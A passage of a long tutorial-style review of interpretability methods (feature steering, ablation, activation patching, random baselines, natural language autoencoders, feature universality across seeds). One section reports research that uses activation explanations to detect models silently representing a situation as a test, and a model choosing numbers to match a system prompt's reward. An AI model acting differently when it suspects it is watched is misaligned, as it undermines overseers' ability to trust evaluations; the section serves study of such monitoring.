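A label can fit a feature across its whole activation range and still leave open whether the network uses the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2. Feature 9508 in layer 8 responds to the word "primary", and its most promoted tokens are all spellings of that word, but strengthening its activation did not make the model write "primary". At moderate strength, a sentence beginning "She saw a" continued normally. At high strength, the continuation became "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature carries information about the word that has just appeared.

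Feature 8827 in layer 22, by contrast, promotes "hair", although none of the tokens that activate it most are on the list of tokens it promotes. Strengthening it produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of each model mostly matched the tokens that activate them and had almost no direct effect on the output. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both measures.

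### Ablation, steering and activation patching

To find out what a feature does, a reader has to change it while the model runs. In the table, x is the list of activations at one place in the model, d is the feature's direction, and f(x) is the feature's activation.

| Intervention | New activations | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | x − f(x)d | Whether the output changes when the feature is missing |
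| Steering | x + αd | Whether adding the feature changes the output |
| Activation patching | x*, recorded on another input | Whether this part of the model carries the difference between the two inputs |

To ablate a feature, the reader runs a prompt, notes the probability of the word of interest, and runs the prompt again with a hook that subtracts f(x)d at each token. A common shortcut is to replace x with the dictionary's reconstruction minus the feature, but this also discards everything the dictionary fails to capture, which can change the output by itself. Arad and colleagues steer this way, so anyone using their formula should compare the result with both the original model and a run on the unsteered reconstruction.

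Arad and colleagues set the steering strength, α, to a multiple of the highest feature activation at the position being steered. Too little steering has no effect, and too much makes the model repeat a word such as "hair", so a claim about steering should report the strength used and the share of outputs that still made sense.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate patching with landmarks. The reader runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. The reader can also patch a single direction v of length 1:

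x_new = x + (v·x* − v·x)v

This gives x the other input's value along v and leaves the rest of x alone.

Neuronpedia has a hosted steering tool and a circuit tracer, so readers can try steering in a browser if the site supports the model. Readers generally need public weights to patch between two prompts, remove a feature's exact contribution at each token, or repeat a test with many random directions. They can run the model locally or through a remote service such as NDIF's.

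A network can use a feature even when ablating it changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two internal units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating either unit alone changes nothing because the other is enough, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that A can affect the output. Large networks have similar backups, so a negative ablation is worth following with steering or patching.

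### A large ratio with almost no effect

Suppose a reader believes that a feature in a late layer makes a model write "sampling". After "The survey chose households by random", the model gives "sampling" a probability of 40%, and ablating the feature by subtracting f(x)d lowers this to 22%. Any disturbance of that size might have had the same effect, so the reader instead subtracts a random direction, scaled to the same length as f(x)d at each token, and repeats this with 99 different directions.

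The reader then steers with the same feature on "The chef added some", where "sampling" is a very unlikely next word. These are invented results for both tests:

| Test | Baseline | Feature changed | Random directions, average | Ratio to baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, survey prompt | 40% | 22% | 39% | 0.55 | −18 points |
| Steering, chef prompt | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.0004% | 100 | +0.02 points |

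A paper could truthfully report that steering made "sampling" 100 times more likely while random directions only doubled its probability. But even with steering, "sampling" would be the next word in only about 2 of 10,000 completions of the chef prompt. The ablation has a smaller ratio but changes the next word in about 18 of 100 completions.

A significance test would not reveal this. With B random controls, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates

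p = (1 + number of controls with an effect at least as large) ÷ (B + 1).

If none of the 99 random directions matches the feature's effect in either test, p is 0.01 for both. This p-value shows that the effect is specific to the feature's direction, but it does not measure the effect's size. Ratios matter when the output is rare and harmful, such as a leaked password, so the most useful report gives all three probabilities. Readers limited to a web page can use an unrelated feature from the same dictionary, at a similar strength, as a rough control.

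### When a patch opens a path the network does not use

Researchers often find a direction v by having a program adjust it until patching along it changes the output as intended. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along such a direction can change the output even though the network normally computes its answer another way.

Their toy network has three hidden units. For an input x, H1 and H3 both equal x, and H2 is always 0. The output is 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3, so only H3 contributes and the output equals x. Patching from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes H1 and H2 equally, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

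The patch succeeds perfectly, even though H1 has no effect on the output and H2 never varies on real inputs. The difference in H1 between the two inputs determines how far the patch moves the activations, and H2 turns that movement into a change in the output. Makelov and colleagues call H1 causally disconnected and H2 dormant. They expect this combination to be common in MLP layers because these layers have more hidden units than outputs, so many directions have no effect on the output.

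On an input of 1, setting H1 and H2 entirely to zero leaves the output at 1, which reveals the problem. Ablating the direction doesn't reveal it, because that lowers the output to 0, exactly as removing H3 would.

Makelov and colleagues used a similar comparison on GPT-2. They gave the model a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands over some milk, and the model had to name Mary as the recipient. Their search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments supported, so they do not reject the method as a whole. They concede that an MLP layer could look unimportant because it contains two real signals that cancel out, but they find it implausible that this happens in layer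 after layer.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the path through H2 exists and that a method that finds it has discovered a fact about how the network represents information. They add that the toy network can be described in more than one way, because x equals x − x + x.

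Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is to the test for spotting an illusion. The test splits a direction into a part that doesn't affect the output of the next weights and a part that does, then patches with only the second part. If the effect mostly disappears, the test classifies the direction as illusory. When Wu and colleagues applied the test to H3, which everyone agrees is the real path, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5.

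The 1.8 results from skipping a rescaling step. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but the part that remains after the split is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, so H3 passes. However, the mixed direction from the original example also passes with rescaling, and without it scores 2.6, better than H3. With or without rescaling, the test fails to separate the misleading direction from the real one in this network. That failure supports the objection, although the 1.8 does not.

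Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching in the MLP layers produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 gets the original task right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the gap between the two names' scores shrank, as a fraction of the original gap. If the gap falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75%, but the model still prefers the same name. This resembles the chef prompt, where the choice of measure made a small effect look large.

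Nobody disputes the arithmetic of the toy example, which is enough to show that a successful patch does not establish which path the network normally uses. Wu and colleagues are right that the unusual path is part of the network, so the disagreement matters less when claims are worded carefully. A successful patch is enough to support the claim that changing this direction can change the answer, but the claim that the network computes the answer with this direction also requires evidence from ordinary runs, such as the effect of removing the whole component.

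### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability researchers need a similar check, in which they run the whole method on a network with random weights and see whether it still produces an explanation.

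The paper tries this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT were better than guessing at predicting whether film reviews were positive or negative. But none did significantly better than the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

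A successful probe doesn't show that the network learned to compute what the probe detects. Even a network with random weights passes on much of what is in the words, and a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews. These results don't mean that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The gap between trained and random models also widened in the later layers, although it did not reach significance.

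A third experiment tested how well probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layer, the difference between the trained and random models was far beyond chance. The model's layers therefore add geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

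What a random baseline tests depends on which parts of the network are randomised. GPT-2's feature 2936, for "sampling", is computed from the activations before the first layer, so randomising the layers above would leave its page unchanged. Randomising the embeddings as well would test whether the feature depends on anything GPT-2 learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues that found apparently interpretable SAE features in randomly initialised language models.

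The paper argues that improving methods often means adding statistics, since many improvements so far, including random baselines for probes, are statistical remedies under other names. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. The computation required is a weak excuse for skipping the check, since randomly rotating the activations at one layer takes at most one run of the model, and 20 random controls are enough for p to fall below 0.05.

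### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some normally and some with one part restricted:

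| Dictionary | Variance explained | Classifying text with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder, trained directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as Paris being in France, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. The dictionary whose directions stayed close to their random starting values had an automated label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

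Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. The table supports a weaker claim, because the best baseline differs from column to column and none matches the trained SAE in all three. In tests across several layers and models, with three seeds each, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on classifying text, and 20 of 30 on editing. A random encoder also did much worse on labels, with about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

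The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, far above the 0.02 typical of two random directions in this model, so the directions had plenty of room to learn. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active, and label scores depend on little else. A stricter test by Korznikov and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 with a real feature, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

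The design of the editing test may partly explain this. The test trains a program to choose which of 73,728 features to change, and with that many options, even arbitrary directions may combine into a successful edit. In that case, a high score depends as much on how the program selects features as on the dictionary itself.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features the SAEs recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in real text, so the percentages may not carry over to real models. But the test shows that an SAE can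 reconstruct activations well even when most of its features are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

Random directions explained 57% of the variance when Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the spread of real activations, but only 43% when all directions were equally likely. Matched directions are therefore the stricter control, which is also useful to know for steering tests.

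### Choosing features that steer well

Arad and colleagues were responding to an earlier negative result. A steering benchmark called AxBench had found SAE features much less effective than simple alternatives. They suspected that the features had been poorly chosen, since researchers usually pick them by what activates them. Their output score measures how much strengthening a feature raises the probability of its promoted tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It takes a single run of the model per feature. The table gives AxBench's combined score for expressing the concept, writing fluently and following the instruction, on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

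| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a method of further training | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which compares the third row with the first. Much of that gain appeared when they reran the benchmark without selecting features, perhaps because they sampled different instructions. Selecting features multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The third row also appears to average only the concepts whose features passed, while the other methods were scored on every concept.

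Selection does help, though. In a separate experiment, Arad and colleagues compared it with keeping random subsets of the same size, which brought no significant improvement. The benefit of selection remained when they looked only at late layers, so it did not come just from choosing late-layer features. However, the experiment measured success by whether the model generated the same promoted tokens that the output score uses, which favours the score.

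None of this answers the objection from Korznikov and colleagues. A large random dictionary would also contain some directions that promote a coherent set of words, and selecting by output score would find them. The missing experiment is to apply the same selection to random directions and compare the best of them with the best learned features.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best choice for steering towards it. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that how closely a feature's direction resembles others in the dictionary partly predicts how much steering it needs, with a rank correlation of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, this resemblance predicted only whether a feature could be steered at all. A reader who fails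 to steer with one feature has therefore learned little about others with similar labels.

### Tools that translate activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English, without a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds NLAs from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads the passages and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, and for three Claude models the text preserved 60% to 80% of the variance.

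That reward doesn't require the text to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by having a monitoring model use NLA text to recognise the true account of an activation. The model chose the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. It did so in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%.

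The verbaliser works only from an activation, which contains the gist of the original passage, and as a language model it can fill in likely details. For a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often correct than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

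Checking an NLA's description against the passage works only for claims about the passage. The interesting claims concern something the model did not write, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, and they need other controls. One simple control is to give an ordinary language model the same passage, without the activation, and ask for the same kind of description. If that description includes the same claim, the NLA's claim is weak evidence, because the passage was enough to guess it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably score highly on all their accuracy tests, so those scores cannot rule out guessing.

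Another check is to change one detail and read the activations again. On Neuronpedia, where Lin and Chanin host NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, users can edit either side of a conversation, such as by changing "cat" to "dog" in the model's reply. For larger tests, the API accepts 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens, which is enough for a few dozen matched pairs of short prompts. A reader should decide in advance which words in the explanation ought to change, since almost any edit will change some of them.

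A stronger check is to intervene on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. They used the same technique to change the planned rhyme in a couplet.

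This shows that the activation affects the choice of number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also see it as evidence that the NLA captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld object that the steering direction contains the content of the edit, so the model may be responding as it would to a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment also depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not replicate the behaviour through Anthropic's public API.

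The same dispute applies to their most consequential use of NLAs, which is detecting when a model represents a situation as a test without writing that it is one. They read explanations for 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any explanation mentioned testing. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern. A fairer comparison would include prompts that look artificial but are not tests, and tests that look like ordinary requests.

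Activation oracles answer a reader's question about an activation, such as whether the user is Russian. The question suggests an answer, which makes guessing harder to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10%. One oracle explained a model's response about electronic locks with an invented story about a memorable brand name. Readers can ask the same question in several wordings, including one that suggests the opposite answer, and can also ask it about activations from unrelated texts. If the oracle also says the user is Russian when given activations from a cake recipe, it is answering the question without using the activation.

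Other researchers have since tested NLAs, and results differ on whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat in Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the text became more useful for predicting behaviour. It proposes a different training reward that limits the increase. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that longer training could lower performance on some auditing tasks. It also presents extensions that let an NLA use activations from several layers and positions, and that reduce the number of false claims. Outsiders can run NLAs only for open models, so the increase in Gemma is more relevant to them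 than the result for Claude.

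## Checking whether a finding holds in another seed, dictionary or model

A finding can pass every intervention test in one network and still be specific to that network. A reader can check this by changing the model's random seed, its stage of training, the dictionary or the model family. Each change requires a different public release and supports a different conclusion.

| What changes | Releases that allow the comparison | What agreement would show |
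|---|---|---|
| The model's seed | MultiBERTs, Stanford's GPT-2 runs, PolyPythias | The finding does not depend on the random choices in one training run |
| The stage of training | Checkpoints of the GPT-2 runs, PolyPythias and OLMo | The finding is stable, and roughly when it appeared |
| The dictionary | The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 | The feature does not depend on the random choices in one SAE's training |
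| The model family | Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with their dictionaries | The finding does not depend on one developer's design and data |

### What training runs have in common

MultiBERTs contains 25 fully trained copies of BERT, but intermediate checkpoints for only five of them. Stanford's collection has ten GPT-2 runs, five in each of two sizes, with 600 checkpoints per run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each. Another team trained ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters but has not released the checkpoints, so outsiders can compare seeds only in models much smaller than the ones people use.

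In the new PolyPythias runs, the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the training text. If a neuron is missing from one of these runs, either could be the reason.

Runs that differ only in their seed usually reach similar accuracy but often give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and settled at about 0.5. On questions with four options, if each model spreads its answers evenly across the options, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs choose the same option about 62% of the time.

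Testing on a single extra seed can also be misleading. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had spikes in training error and unusual final accuracy. A reader who tested a claim only on seed 3 might reject it because of a problem with that run.

### Matching neurons between runs

Neuron numbers stay the same throughout one training run, so a reader can follow a neuron from checkpoint to checkpoint. Between runs the numbers are arbitrary, and the reader has to find each neuron's counterpart by running both models on the same text and correlating their activations. This invented example compares a neuron in one run with three neurons in another:

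| Token | Run 1, neuron A | Run 2, neuron B | Run 2, neuron C | Run 2, neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| sampling | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| samples | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| paint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with A** | | **0.99** | **−0.46** | **0.46** |

B is the match for A because correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it doesn't matter that B's activations are nearly twice as large. D responds to one of the same words as A, but also to "red".

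With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will have a fairly high correlation even if the two runs have no neurons in common. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore mixed the second model's neurons at random, found the mixture that best matched neuron A, and subtracted its correlation from that of the best real neuron. If the best mixture reached 0.40 in the example, the excess correlation would be 0.59. They averaged the excess over four other runs and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5.

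On 100 million tokens, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 Medium run, or 1.27%, passed the threshold of 0.5 (the paper gives 1.23%). The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Each comparison was between models that differed only in their seed, so models with different designs would probably agree even less. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold has no principled basis.

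The neurons that recur are mostly easy to describe. Many respond to a single word, to a comma just before the current token, or to a topic such as medicine, and 18 of the 26 letters each have a universal neuron. A neuron that an author picked for a figure because it was clear is therefore more likely than 1 in 80 to recur, though the study doesn't establish how much more likely.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the measurement on the five GPT-2 Small runs at three checkpoints:

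| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Whether a neuron counts as universal depends far more on the choice of threshold than on the stage of training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in the last two layers over 90% were. The 5.71% is not directly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues used 5 million tokens and compared the reference run with each of the others separately.

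Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the outputs of all universal neurons to zero changed GPT-2's predictions much more than zeroing all the other neurons. Taken literally, this means that 94% of GPT-2 Small's MLP neurons contribute little to its predictions. The result is surprising enough that it is worth rerunning the test on the public models before relying on it.

Runs with few universal neurons may still have learned the same things. For example, two runs could both represent Korean text, one with a single neuron and the other with a direction spread over fifty. Dictionaries might recover the shared feature in both cases, but only if training a dictionary twice gives the same features.

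### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the seed that set the SAEs' starting weights differed.

Both SAEs describe the same activations, so their features can be compared by direction, using cosine similarity. (Directions from two separate models have no common coordinates, which is why Gurnee and colleagues compared activations.) Suppose that each dictionary has two features, with these similarities:

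| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature A1** | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| **Feature A2** | 0.90 | 0.30 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, but a one-to-one matching can pair it with only one of them. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives the higher total similarity (1.70 against 1.25). The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, even for thousands of features. Paulo and Belrose ran it twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

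By this rule, the two Pythia dictionaries, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour gave nearly the same share, so the one-to-one rule does not explain the result. But the rule misses features that one dictionary splits into parts. If the second SAE represents a feature as an equal mixture of three orthogonal directions, the feature's similarity to each is 1/√3, or 0.58, and it counts as unshared even though the second dictionary contains all of it. The 42% therefore probably understates how much information the dictionaries share, though it is a fair measure of how many individual feature pages would have a counterpart.

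Features shared by both dictionaries had better labels on average, but a feature with a good label can still lack a counterpart. One feature, for definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, had a label that scored 0.91 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.27.

Smaller dictionaries, fewer active features per token and longer training all increased the overlap. Older SAEs that penalise large activations overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries of this older type had found that more than 90% of features were shared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

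Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why this can happen. Accurate reconstruction alone can't single out one dictionary, because anyone could remix the features and undo this in the decoder without changing the reconstruction. Preferring few active features rules out most remixes, but several quite different dictionaries can score about equally well.

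A paper that reports "the features of Llama 3 8B" from one dictionary has therefore found one of several possible lists. If the paper claims that the model has no feature for some concept, a dictionary trained with another seed may contain one. It is safer to claim that a direction responds to legal text, or that removing it changes the output, because a reader can test that direction in the model whether or not another SAE finds it.

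With Gemma Scope 2, a reader can look for a feature's counterpart in a dictionary trained with another seed, then check whether the two are active on the same tokens. The original Gemma Scope is unsuitable for this because every SAE in it started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind. Even the agreement between its layers may be partly due to that shared seed.

### Two explanations of the same small network

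Researchers can also disagree about what a finding is before anyone tests whether it generalises. The best-documented case concerns networks that combine permutations. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to name the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. It has a single hidden layer, and researchers can test it on all 14,400 possible inputs.

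Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each rearrangement a so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. Such an assignment is called a representation. In this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

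trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ undoes c. For the right answer the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In their main network, scores computed this way from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output. Removing the directions for the larger representation's product ρ(a)ρ(b) destroyed the network's performance, while removing the parts that the theory treats as noise did no harm.

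Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks with different seeds. Most learned two representations, but which ones and how many varied. They called this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a general method but differ in the particular features they learn.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found that it used a different method. In their account, a neuron might test whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. This depends on where the first rearrangement puts object 1 and which place the second rearrangement moves to place 5. The neuron receives a number for each of these two places (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4), with the sign reversed for one of them, so the numbers cancel exactly when the places match. Twenty-five tests of this kind identify the answer. The rearrangements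 that contribute the same number form a set called a coset.

Stander and colleagues did find the correlations with matrix traces, but they showed that counting shared cosets would produce them too. They could not find the stored matrices or the multiplication, except for the simplest representation, which consists only of the numbers 1 and −1. They also tested a prediction that does not follow from the matrix account. The network's neurons output zero for any negative sum, which discards half of the mismatches, so they predicted that using the absolute value instead would reduce the error, and it did.

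Ablation could not settle the dispute, because largely the same weights are important in both theories. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not fit their theory, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. Chughtai and colleagues got an equally good result for their own theory.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, a different team from the one in the patching dispute, found structure that explains both sets of observations. The representation's matrices are in the weights, but they act on a small set of vectors that they only shuffle. For the most common large representation there are five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. The first rearrangement, x, contributes this number to a neuron:

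bᵀρ(x)a,

where b is one of the five vectors and a is fixed. Whatever x is, the matrix turns b into one of the same five vectors, so the number has at most five values. All the rearrangements that give the same value form a coset. Chughtai and colleagues had identified the matrices, and Stander and colleagues had identified the five values.

To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. A wrong or incomplete explanation would give a weak guarantee. For 45% of their networks the guarantee was at least 95%, and the program ran three times faster than testing every input. Neither earlier explanation alone gave them a useful guarantee. The other 55% of networks may work differently in some respect, or the calculated minimum may be far below their actual accuracy.

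Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue for ongoing public review. They describe the first two accounts as partly correct but incomparable because of their methods. "Incomparable" seems too strong, since Stander and colleagues copied the earlier setup and went through its evidence point by point, which let readers see where the accounts conflicted.

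*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tries to predict what a new seed will learn by calculating, from the task alone, where the network's input weights should end up. For five objects, they should end up in one of two 16-dimensional subspaces of a 120-dimensional space. Networks on this task memorise their training examples long before they can handle new ones. Across 20 seeds, they took between 27,600 and 160,500 steps to handle new examples. When Jeong and colleagues confined the weights to one of the predicted subspaces from the start, the typical number of steps fell from 64,050 to 150. Different random selections of training examples changed the delay but not where the weights ended up. Some of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks also learned larger representations, so the two predicted subspaces, which are the smallest candidates, may not cover every run.

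### Predicting which findings will carry over

Nobody can calculate in this way where training will lead a language model. Two recent proposals instead set out what a researcher should specify before claiming that a finding generalises.

Trott lists five ways in which a component of one model can correspond to a component of another: what it does, where it is, when it develops, how it connects to other components, and which region of weight space it occupies. As a test, Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes. These heads appeared in all of the models after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their position was less consistent, and in the smallest model they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

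Trott also reports correlations of 0.99 between the growth curves of different seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between different model sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence than the shared starting time, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The starting time concerns where the heads attend, and Trott did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

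Trott expects components to generalise best when their function is close to the model's training task of predicting tokens. The universal neurons for single words and preceding commas fit this expectation. A feature for something more abstract, such as sycophantic praise, would be less likely to generalise.

Joshi and colleagues are concerned with the evidence for a claim, and mostly with whether it will hold on new inputs to the same model. They distinguish three kinds of claim:

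- **Association:** the feature is active when the model refuses a request.
- **Intervention:** strengthening the feature makes refusals more common on the tested prompts.
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, the model would have refused if the feature had been stronger.

Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. They judged the strength of a claim partly by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so the figure reflects the field's vocabulary as much as its errors.

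Their proposal also predicts some failures. If a dataset's positive reviews are all about films and its negative ones are all about restaurants, no method can determine from that dataset whether a feature tracks sentiment or topic. A researcher who labels the feature "sentiment" should expect the label to fail on positive restaurant reviews, and a reader can test this by writing a few.

Neither proposal gives the probability that a finding in Gemma will hold in Qwen. Estimating it would require a representative sample of language models, but as Trott points out, the available models exist because of particular research and commercial interests.

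## Retesting a closed model's result on open models: planning of rhymes

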